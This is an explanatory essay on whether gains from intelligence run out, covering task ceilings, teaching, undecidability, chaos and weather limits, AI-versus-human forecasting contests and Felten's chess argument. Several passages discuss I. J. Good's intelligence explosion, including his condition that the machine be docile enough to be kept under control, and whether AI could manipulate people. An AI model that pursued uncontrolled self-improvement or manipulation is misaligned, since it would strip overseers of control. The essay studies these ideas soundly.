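# The limits of superintelligence: do gains from intelligence run out, and could it make any learner much better?

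## What would it mean for intelligence to have limits?

The limits of superintelligence are an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI). If someone built a mind far more capable than any human, how much could it do that people cannot, and at what point would more intelligence stop helping? The question covers both the mind's own work, such as proving theorems or forecasting elections, and its ability to teach others. For example, could it teach a dog arithmetic, a chimpanzee grammar, or an average pupil enough mathematics to do research?

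*What Is the Nature of Your Intelligence?*, in The Amherst Student, takes it for granted that a goldfish can't learn calculus, a squirrel can't learn natural selection and a dog can't learn the rules of logic. Most people would expect the dog to fail too. But every teacher who has tried so far was human, so that expectation assumes the failure is due to the animal's limits rather than our teaching.

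Discussions of superintelligence tend to confuse how well it could do a task with how much better it could make someone else at that task. The answers can differ widely. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that chess software on an ordinary laptop now beats the best human players. That fact alone does not tell us how much a club player would improve by studying with it. They also think it uncontroversial that AI would be much better at playing chess than at teaching kindergarten, and they use the contrast to show that superior information processing helps more in some fields than in others. The contrast also happens to illustrate the difference between doing and teaching, since a kindergarten teacher succeeds only if the children learn.

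Better teaching can also help where greater intelligence no longer improves performance. Against a sound opponent at noughts and crosses, the best possible result is a draw, so a superintelligence would do no better than a careful ten-year-old. But a better teacher might still halve the time a four-year-old needs to learn the game.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, which Sotala takes as a starting point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Bostrom distinguished three kinds. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do, a collective one combines many smaller intellects, and a quality one is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In teaching, a speed superintelligence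 could prepare a lesson in a second, but the pupil would still take it in at human speed. A collective one could give every child on Earth a private tutor. Only a quality superintelligence might offer explanations that no human teacher would ever have found, and Barak and Edelman complain that nobody has defined this kind well.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a stronger notion, a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. This notion is useful for proving limits because no weaker mind can do anything that such a mind cannot.

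Sotala defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from some 70 earlier ones. In their formal version, the agent chooses an action at each time step and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is its capacity to gather reward across all the environments it might encounter. Sotala takes this to mean that a more intelligent agent needs fewer observations to predict which of its actions will earn reward.

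*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not one linear quantity and warns against inferring broad capacities from excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test. This is a sound objection to measuring intelligence with a single number, but it settles little about limits. If Anyone Builds It replies, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still far outstrip chimpanzees. "More intelligent" can therefore serve as shorthand for "better at a wide range of tasks", provided that nobody infers from it how good the system is at a particular task, such as teaching.

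Returns to intelligence are how much more a mind achieves at a task for each increase in its intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, popularized the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei proposed asking the same about additional intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring pilots, and a research team that has run out of data may likewise gain little by becoming smarter. The economist Jones opened a paper on AI with Amodei's question.

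A task ceiling is the best result any mind could reach on a task, given the information, time and resources allowed. If we plot results against intelligence, returns are the slope of the curve and the ceiling is its highest possible point. The slope can flatten long before the curve reaches the ceiling. For example, if each doubling of intelligence closes half the remaining gap, a mind that starts at 50 percent of the ceiling goes to 75 percent, then 87.5, then about 94. It never stops improving, but the third doubling adds only a quarter as much as the first. Better instruments or more time can also raise the ceiling.

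A learner, finally, is any system that changes its behaviour through experience, whether a person, an animal or a machine.

### Who raised the question

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the unlimited view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had sketched the mechanism as early as 1959, according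 to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our powers.

In Good's argument, a machine builds a successor with a different internal design, so it doesn't have to teach anyone. The argument does require returns to intelligence in machine design to stay high from one generation to the next. If each machine improves on its predecessor by less than the one before did, the intelligence explosion may die out.

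Sceptics have pointed out that people, though far cleverer than any animal, have never raised an animal's intelligence to their own level. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used this argument as part of his case in a New Yorker essay, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) lists as *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*.

The dispute revived in 2026 as AI systems began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) pairs OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with the claim that intelligence alone does not deliver unlimited progress. The AI researcher François Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Towell quotes this remark in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and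 judges it mostly wrong. Naam (2026) gave a sceptical account of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) traced the dispute back to Good but doubted that it is the right one to have.

A limit on intelligence can also mean a cap that people choose to impose. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) describes people at a Berkeley conference in October debating whether to restrict how smart a language model may become. Such a policy has no bearing on whether intelligence runs out of uses by itself.

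### Three ways of helping a learner

A superintelligence could help a learner by doing the task for it, by teaching it, or by changing its brain or hardware.

Doing a task for someone is the most familiar way to help them. NASA employed human "computers" until the 1960s. Today, Barak and Edelman note, a ten-dollar calculator is better at calculation than any living person. Its owner gets the right answers, but their mental arithmetic doesn't change.

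Teaching means improving a learner only through what it is shown, told or rewarded for. All learning changes the brain, but teaching does so only through the learner's own senses and learning mechanisms. Some other animals also teach in this sense. Adult meerkats, for example, adjust what they give their young as the young grow more skilled, but Scientific American's *Is Pedagogy Specific to Humans?* adds that they teach only scorpion-eating, whereas humans can teach and learn just about anything.

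Changing the brain or hardware directly would not involve the senses. For an animal or a person, it would mean drugs, altered genes or implants, and for a machine, a larger network or a different architecture. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* holds that more or faster neurons might make us smarter but would soon run into physical limits too, and that size alone does little, since a cow is no smarter than a mouse despite having a brain over 100 times larger.

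These routes face different obstacles, so an answer for one doesn't settle the others. When a system does the task itself, success depends only on the task and the system's own ability. When it teaches, success also depends on the learner's limits. Rebuilding the learner's brain may remove those limits, so a dog that did algebra after such an operation would not show what training can do for dogs. Likewise, centuries of failure to school animals are evidence against the teaching route but not against Good's machine, which would redesign its successors rather than teach them.

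Real cases mix the routes. Suppose a dog is asked "one plus two", its earpiece buzzes three times, and it barks three times. The earpiece has done the sum, and the dog has only learned to copy buzzes. A pupil with pen and paper has a better claim to the answer, since the paper only stores what the pupil works out. The practical test is to decide in advance which tools the learner may keep, take the helper away, and see what the learner can still do.

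### What the outcome of teaching depends on

The outcome of teaching depends on the teacher's skill, the channel between teacher and learner, the learner's capacity, and its willingness.

The teacher's skill includes knowing the subject, recognizing what the learner has misunderstood, and choosing the next example to address it. The channel is whatever can pass between teacher and learner: words, gestures, pictures, rewards, and the learner's answers and mistakes. The channel's speed also matters, and Amodei counts communication with people among the processes whose speed is set by the outside world, however intelligent the teacher is.

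Capacity is what the learner can hold in memory, attend to and represent. The Amherst Student gives an example that separates capacity from the channel, in which Darwin can talk to dogs fluently and spends his time explaining natural selection to a pet dog named Huxley. Huxley would know no more than before, even though the channel was perfect. Bostrom made a similar point about animals that fall short of human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". Sotala explains that these animals lack the faculties needed to turn observations into useful predictions.

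Another kind of limit is other people's willingness to be persuaded. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would bring much power over other people, and they invite anyone who disagrees to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The child understands the argument but still wants the toy.

Making the teacher more intelligent directly improves only the teacher's skill. It can affect the rest indirectly. A cleverer teacher might use pictures instead of speech, cut a lesson into pieces small enough for a poor memory, or discover which reward a bored animal will work for. People already get dogs to do a great deal this way. These methods make better use of the learner's capacity and motives, but they don't enlarge its brain.

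How much this matters depends on how the factors combine, and two crude models show the range. In the first, the outcome is a product:

outcome = skill × channel × capacity × willingness

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. In the first model, a perfect teacher can at most double the outcome if the best human teachers have a skill of 0.5, but can multiply it by twenty if their skill is 0.05. In the second model, the weakest factor alone determines the outcome, as with the pilots and planes, so a better teacher helps only if teaching was the weakest factor. Neither formula is an empirically established law. Under both, the case for spectacular teaching depends on human teachers falling far short of the best possible teacher.

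That claim is hard to check, because a learner's capacity can only be observed together with the teaching it received. When a chimpanzee fails to learn grammar, a weak learner or a poor teaching method would explain the failure equally well. The obvious way to tell them apart is to vary the teaching while keeping the learner the same. If very different methods, some much better than others, all stall at the same point, the learner is the more likely cause.

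### How much better is "dramatically better"?

Researchers usually report the results of teaching as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose pupils in ordinary classes average 60 marks with a spread of 20, and similar pupils with a tutor average 66. The effect is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3 SD. If marks follow a bell curve, this gain moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. A gain of 1 SD would move the same pupil to the 84th percentile, and 2 SD to about the 98th.

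The size of a gain in standard deviations (SD) depends on how much scores vary within the group. Six extra marks come to 0.6 SD in a selective school, where the SD might be only 10. The same six marks would come to less in a school with a wider spread, even though the pupils there had learned just as much. For a dog doing arithmetic, there may be no meaningful spread of scores to divide by.

For human pupils, a reasonable threshold for "dramatically better" is a gain of 2 standard deviations (SD) over ordinary teaching, enough to lift an average pupil to the level of the top 2 or 3 in 100. For an animal, the threshold is a skill that the best-trained members of its species have never shown, and for a machine, it is a level that a model of the same size does not reach under the best current training. In every case the learner must perform without the teacher, some time after the lessons have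 ended. The threshold is deliberately high because a smaller gain, such as 0.3 SD across a whole country's schools, would be a great achievement but would not support the belief that a superior mind could teach anyone almost anything.

How fast a learner improves is a separate question from how much it can eventually learn. A dog that learns a trick in a week instead of a month has had a better teacher, but it ends up with the same trick. The two are harder to separate for a human pupil, because someone who masters the school syllabus at twelve has many more years left to reach research mathematics.

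## Which tasks have a ceiling that no intelligence can raise?

No teacher can pass on a skill that no mind can have, so the limits on what a superintelligence could do come before the limits on what it could teach. A task's ceiling can come from the rules of a game, the nature of computation, randomness or chaos. Mathematicians can often prove where the ceiling lies in games and computation. When randomness or chaos sets the ceiling, its height depends on how much a mind can find out about the world, which experts disagree about.

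### Games and computation

Noughts and crosses is a solved game, which means that we know the result of perfect play from the opening position. A computer can find this result by working backwards. It labels every finished board a win, a loss or a draw, then goes back one move at a time to the empty board, giving each board the best label that the player to move can reach. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the grid, so a laptop finds almost at once that the game is a draw. The same reasoning shows that any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information has a fixed result under perfect play, including chess, though nobody knows what the result for chess is. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team showed in 2007, after nearly two decades of work, that it is also a draw.

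Heninger and Johnson give noughts and crosses as an example of a task so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. They contrast it with tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. In both cases, a superintelligence could do little better than people. Even at noughts and crosses, though, a player who knows which traps people fall into will win more often against a careless opponent.

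Computation has absolute limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The decider would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist. Problems of this kind are called undecidable, and the proof applies to any mind that a computer could in principle imitate, including AI systems of any size.

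Turing's theorem rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop, but people can still settle some individual cases. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration worked out which of the very simple theoretical computers called five-state Turing machines eventually stop, including a few that had resisted every attempt for decades. A superintelligence could presumably settle many more such cases than people can, but never all of them.

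Other problems have answers that take too long to find. Suppose a foundation is choosing among projects that help or hinder one another. Checking every combination takes about a thousand trials for 10 projects and about 10¹⁸ for 60, because each extra project doubles the number. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only ten more projects in the same time. For a large class of such problems, called NP-hard, nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. Most experts doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that none does, so a superintelligence might find one. Lacking such a method also matters less in practice than it might seem, because ordinary software quickly finds nearly perfect answers to many of these problems, such as a delivery route only 1 percent longer than the shortest.

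### Randomness

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the outcome depends partly on chance or on unmeasured factors. In forecasting, error can be measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

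Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which gives an average of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. No forecast does better on average. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36 and averages 0.22, so the perfect forecaster gains only 0.01 over a rival who was off by ten percentage points.

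If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, and the forecaster controls only the other term. Because that term is a square, returns to better judgement fall quickly as f approaches q. Halving a ten-point miss removes three quarters of the 0.01 it adds to the score, and eliminating the rest of the miss removes only the last quarter.

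But the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the forecaster could look up a fact that divides these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The irreducible error would then average (0.09 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 0.17. Learning that fact would lower the best possible score by 0.04, four times the improvement from correcting the forecast of 0.6.

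The ceiling on a task therefore depends a lot on whether the missing facts have been recorded. A tireless reader can find a fact buried in a public archive, but thinking harder will not reveal one that nobody has recorded. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely advanced model can extract only what the data contain. A clever mind may still think of new things to measure, and the new data would raise the ceiling.

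### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If δ is the error in measuring the starting state and λ is the rate at which errors grow, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when this reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon T:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, so even large improvements in measurement extend it little. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 6.6 days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. The growth rate of errors matters far more. A tenfold improvement in precision would add 3.3 days if errors doubled daily, and almost 17 if they doubled every five days.

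The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests, because small eddies change faster than large storms, so smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 6.6 days, and each further tenfold gain adds half as much as the one before. The gains would then total about 13 days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists call this accelerating growth of errors the "real" butterfly effect, and it is the main reason to think that detailed weather forecasts have an absolute limit.

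Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain of nothing. Heninger and Johnson answer that such an intellect would need perfect measurements, which physics doesn't allow. Heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the smallest scales, and chaos can amplify it until it affects large-scale events. Proving that a system is chaotic would therefore also prove diminishing returns to intelligence. They allow that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, as with climate, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely.

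Critics reply that a good planner avoids relying on what it can't predict. An engineer who doesn't know when the next gale will come builds the bridge to survive one. Constant correction can also replace prediction. Designers make some fighter aircraft unstable, so that small disturbances grow exponentially unless a flight computer measures and corrects them many times a second. The critics seem right that a mind can fall well short of omniscience and still far outperform people. But correction requires continual measurement and a way to act, and it doesn't help when the task is the prediction itself.

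Machine learning has recently reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. The usual figure of two weeks comes from a 1966 report in which forecast errors doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, set out to challenge the two-week figure with GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. They ran the model from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, using the standard reconstruction of the weather at each one. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have brought the forecast closer to what happened, made those changes, and repeated the process.

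The adjusted starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a subset of 61 cases that Vonich and Hakim adjusted over longer periods, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. But choosing these states requires knowing the future weather, and nobody can yet find them in real time. The adjusted states may have described the starting weather more accurately, or they may have cancelled out GraphCast's own errors. When the researchers gave the same states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

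Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this doubt. They adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead of the starting weather and reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent. Adjusting the starting weather had reduced it by 79 percent, so a good fit in hindsight can't show whether the 
starting weather or the model caused the error. When they accepted only changes to the starting weather that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the reduction in GraphCast's error from those changes alone fell from 79 percent to 31 percent. They now say it is less certain that their 30-day result revealed a longer natural limit, because the model may have overfitted, matching the quirks of one past weather sequence.

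AI weather models may also be unsuitable for finding that limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps lost its skill after 2.0 days and showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the omission an advantage for practical forecasting but a flaw for studying predictability. Vonich and Hakim had instead concluded from the slow error growth that small disturbances may matter less to large weather systems than theory predicts. Both interpretations fit a model trained without small-scale motions, so the two-week limit is less certain than it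 was, but nobody has shown how to forecast past it.

### Are the best human forecasters near the limit?

Elections and wars have no known equations, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they can be predicted. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, nevertheless argues that people are already close to the limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can far outdo people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, mainly those where speed matters, as it does in chess. In many others they see high irreducible error, with human performance "essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they predict something similar for persuasion. They acknowledge that it is unclear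 how much to allow for minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that run too high or too low.

A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote supports the idea that forecasting has a nearby ceiling. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on film takings. If crowds with money at stake can barely improve on a crude formula, the remaining error may be unpredictable. Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He points out that switching from the simple model to the market reduced the error in the sports data half as much as adding the teams' past records to a model that knew only which side was playing at home. Sport is also a poor guide to other subjects, because salary caps and draft systems exist to make matches hard to predict. He thinks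 there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters.

Smith's Noahpinion post suggests that some parts of the world may follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, but not for a machine. He suggests that human language is an example, since linguists never reduced it to simple rules, yet AI models learned to produce it. If politics is like language, a machine could reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people.

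Ordinary people forecast below the ceiling. Barbara Mellers and colleagues showed in 2015 that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The superforecasters may have reached the limit, and AI systems have begun to test that.

### The results so far

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Epoch AI explains that market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, while a program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale on which a perfect forecast scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

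In October 2025 superforecasters still led every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that they scored 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

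Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing this, but its objections have some merit. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure, and that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

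On the market questions, forecasters are also given the current market price. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August had improved on that price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had, and 442 had done worse. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. Market prices may already contain nearly everything that anyone can know, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But a forecaster can match the price by copying it, so this kind of test can show parity much more easily than superiority.

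Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest. Each season, a team of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answers the same questions as a team of the ten best AI bots. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
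|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The second-quarter result in 2025 was clear, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4. A year later the Pros' lead had almost disappeared. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and the Pros held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had published projections in which AI would overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027.

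The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, on 5 September 2026. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning bot's developer estimated that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked at most four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

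Success on these questions may not carry over to others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In November 2026, experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Forecasts over decades have hardly been tested, and both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

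These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully beat trained humans. In the contest closest to their terms, AI has drawn level with a team of professionals. But the bots would also draw level at some point if they were on their way to surpassing humans. The results haven't raised the estimated ceiling by much either, because the best human score had already shown that at least that much was possible, and the bots have only matched it. If the bots led the Pros by 20 points, as the Pros led them in 2025, the prediction would be false on any reasonable reading of "meaningfully".

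The argument for the prediction does look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor say that speed rarely matters outside tasks such as chess, but it seems to be the machines' main advantage in forecasting. Telling the Future reports that an AI model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, and that one system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question about Ethiopia. People who lack the time to look things up have to guess, and at least some of the resulting error can be reduced.

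### Telling a ceiling from a plateau

A score that stops rising may have reached the best possible result, or only the best that current methods and data allow. AI models now forecast the weather well from past data alone, using about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and copy what came next, so it measured the limit of that method and was little guide to how predictable the atmosphere is.

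Proofs establish the ceiling for solved games and undecidable problems. For other tasks, including forecasting, we can use the test suggested earlier for teaching. If very different methods all stall at the same score on the same information, they have probably used that information up. If the score improves when they receive new data, the old data had set the ceiling. Another simple check is to average the forecasts of two rivals who have seen the same evidence. A forecaster who had extracted everything from that evidence would gain nothing from the other's forecast, so if a mixed team of Pros and bots reliably beat both the Pros alone and the bots alone, neither group had been at the ceiling.

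Such tests need many questions. In the earlier example, the forecaster who says 0.7 scores worse than the one who says 0.6 every time the event fails to happen. It would take about 340 independent questions of that kind for the average difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A contest with fewer questions could easily fail to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who was always off by ten percentage points.

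A real election happens only once, so nobody can observe the true probability of its outcome. A simulated world avoids this problem because it can be rerun. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. They can reload a saved game and play it forward many times to see how often each outcome occurs from the same position. From those frequencies they could calculate the irreducible error, and then how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

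## Below the ceiling, do the gains from intelligence shrink?

Even when a task has a very high ceiling, extra intelligence may improve performance only a little. Nobody knows how good a medicine or a computer program could be, so for such work the returns to intelligence matter more than the ceiling. Some researchers think these returns are already low at the human level and fall further above it.

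### Is human thinking already close to the best possible?

Chollet's remark about the ball, posted in March 2026, follows from his definition of intelligence as a conversion ratio, the amount of skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. This ratio has a maximum, because the experience contains only so much to learn. Similarly, raising a car engine's efficiency from 20 to 40 percent halves the fuel bill, but efficiency can't keep doubling. Chollet thinks clever people are close enough to the limit that further gains would be marginal. He grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from tools.

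Noah Smith recalls on Noahpinion that he had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when talking about lunch. Choosing a restaurant probably has a low ceiling, as noughts and crosses does, so the example can't show how far a mind could surpass the best humans at harder work.

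Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from a few examples, but only on some kinds of problem. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best on every possible problem. He argues that evolution fitted the human mind to problems with a handful of parts, such as keeping track of a small group, and that the mind may do badly on others. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because it averages over all possible problems, and in most of those the data are pure noise with nothing to learn. The real world is far more orderly, so one method might still come close to the best on every problem people actually face.

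Towell's argument about working memory, the few items a person can consider at once, is stronger. Chollet counts memory among the things that tools can supply, but someone who writes down 500 variables in a notebook still has to think about them roughly seven at a time. Those 500 variables form nearly 125,000 pairs, compared with 21 for seven variables, and a pattern that involves hundreds of them together may not show up in any handful. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts of a protein can affect one another, and biologists had worked on predicting protein shapes for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold solved the problem.

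Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is the kind of tool he had in mind, since people designed it and trained it on structures that people had measured. But then his limit allows enormous gains in what people can do with tools, and we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could achieve. Towell adds that nobody can follow how AlphaFold reaches its answers. This matters for teaching, because a system might always give a biologist the right structure and still have no explanation that would fit in the biologist's working memory.

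The evidence that people are near the limit has also weakened. Towell cites human scores of about 85 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from few examples, and says that AI systems score significantly lower, which is no longer true. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the original version. The model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score doesn't prove that it learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. But people no longer lead on these puzzles, so a human lead can't be used as evidence that people are near the limit.

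### The argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that the strength of chess programs had risen linearly for over 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. If designing machines is like playing chess, then each multiplication of a machine's intelligence by the same factor would add only the same amount to its ability to design the next one.

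Let I be the machine's intelligence, and suppose that it improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k ln I

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000. Over a long time t, intelligence would grow roughly as t ln t, barely faster than a straight line. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, the more intelligent machine would improve a thousand times as fast, and growth would be exponential. Many other rules fall between these two. If the rate were proportional to the square root of intelligence, for example, a machine a hundred times as intelligent would improve ten times as fast, and intelligence would grow as the square of time. Returns would still shrink and there would be no explosion, but growth would accelerate. Felten admits that nobody knows which rule machine design follows.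 He finds diminishing returns very plausible and thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in an explosion.

His evidence also depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64. The table follows the score through three equal steps of 400 points.

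| Lead in rating points | Expected score | Gain over the row above | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.081 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1,000 |

The third step adds less than a fortieth as much to the score as the first, but all three steps add the same amount to the rating, and each multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost (the last column) by ten. Felten's straight line shows ratings, and a rating is a logarithm of that ratio. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, a hundredfold increase adds about 400 and multiplies the ratio by ten, so the ratio grows as the square root of computing power. Returns on that measure still diminish, but much more slowly than they would if the ratio grew logarithmically.

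The right scale depends on what the extra strength is for. In ordinary games against the same opponent, an engine that extends its lead from 800 to 1,200 rating points would raise its average score only from 0.990 to 0.999. Suppose instead that the engine starts each game without a knight, and that this handicap is equivalent to losing 800 points. The same improvement would then raise its score from 0.50 to 0.91. The number of points a real handicap is worth varies with the players' strength, since a grandmaster makes better use of an extra knight than a beginner does.

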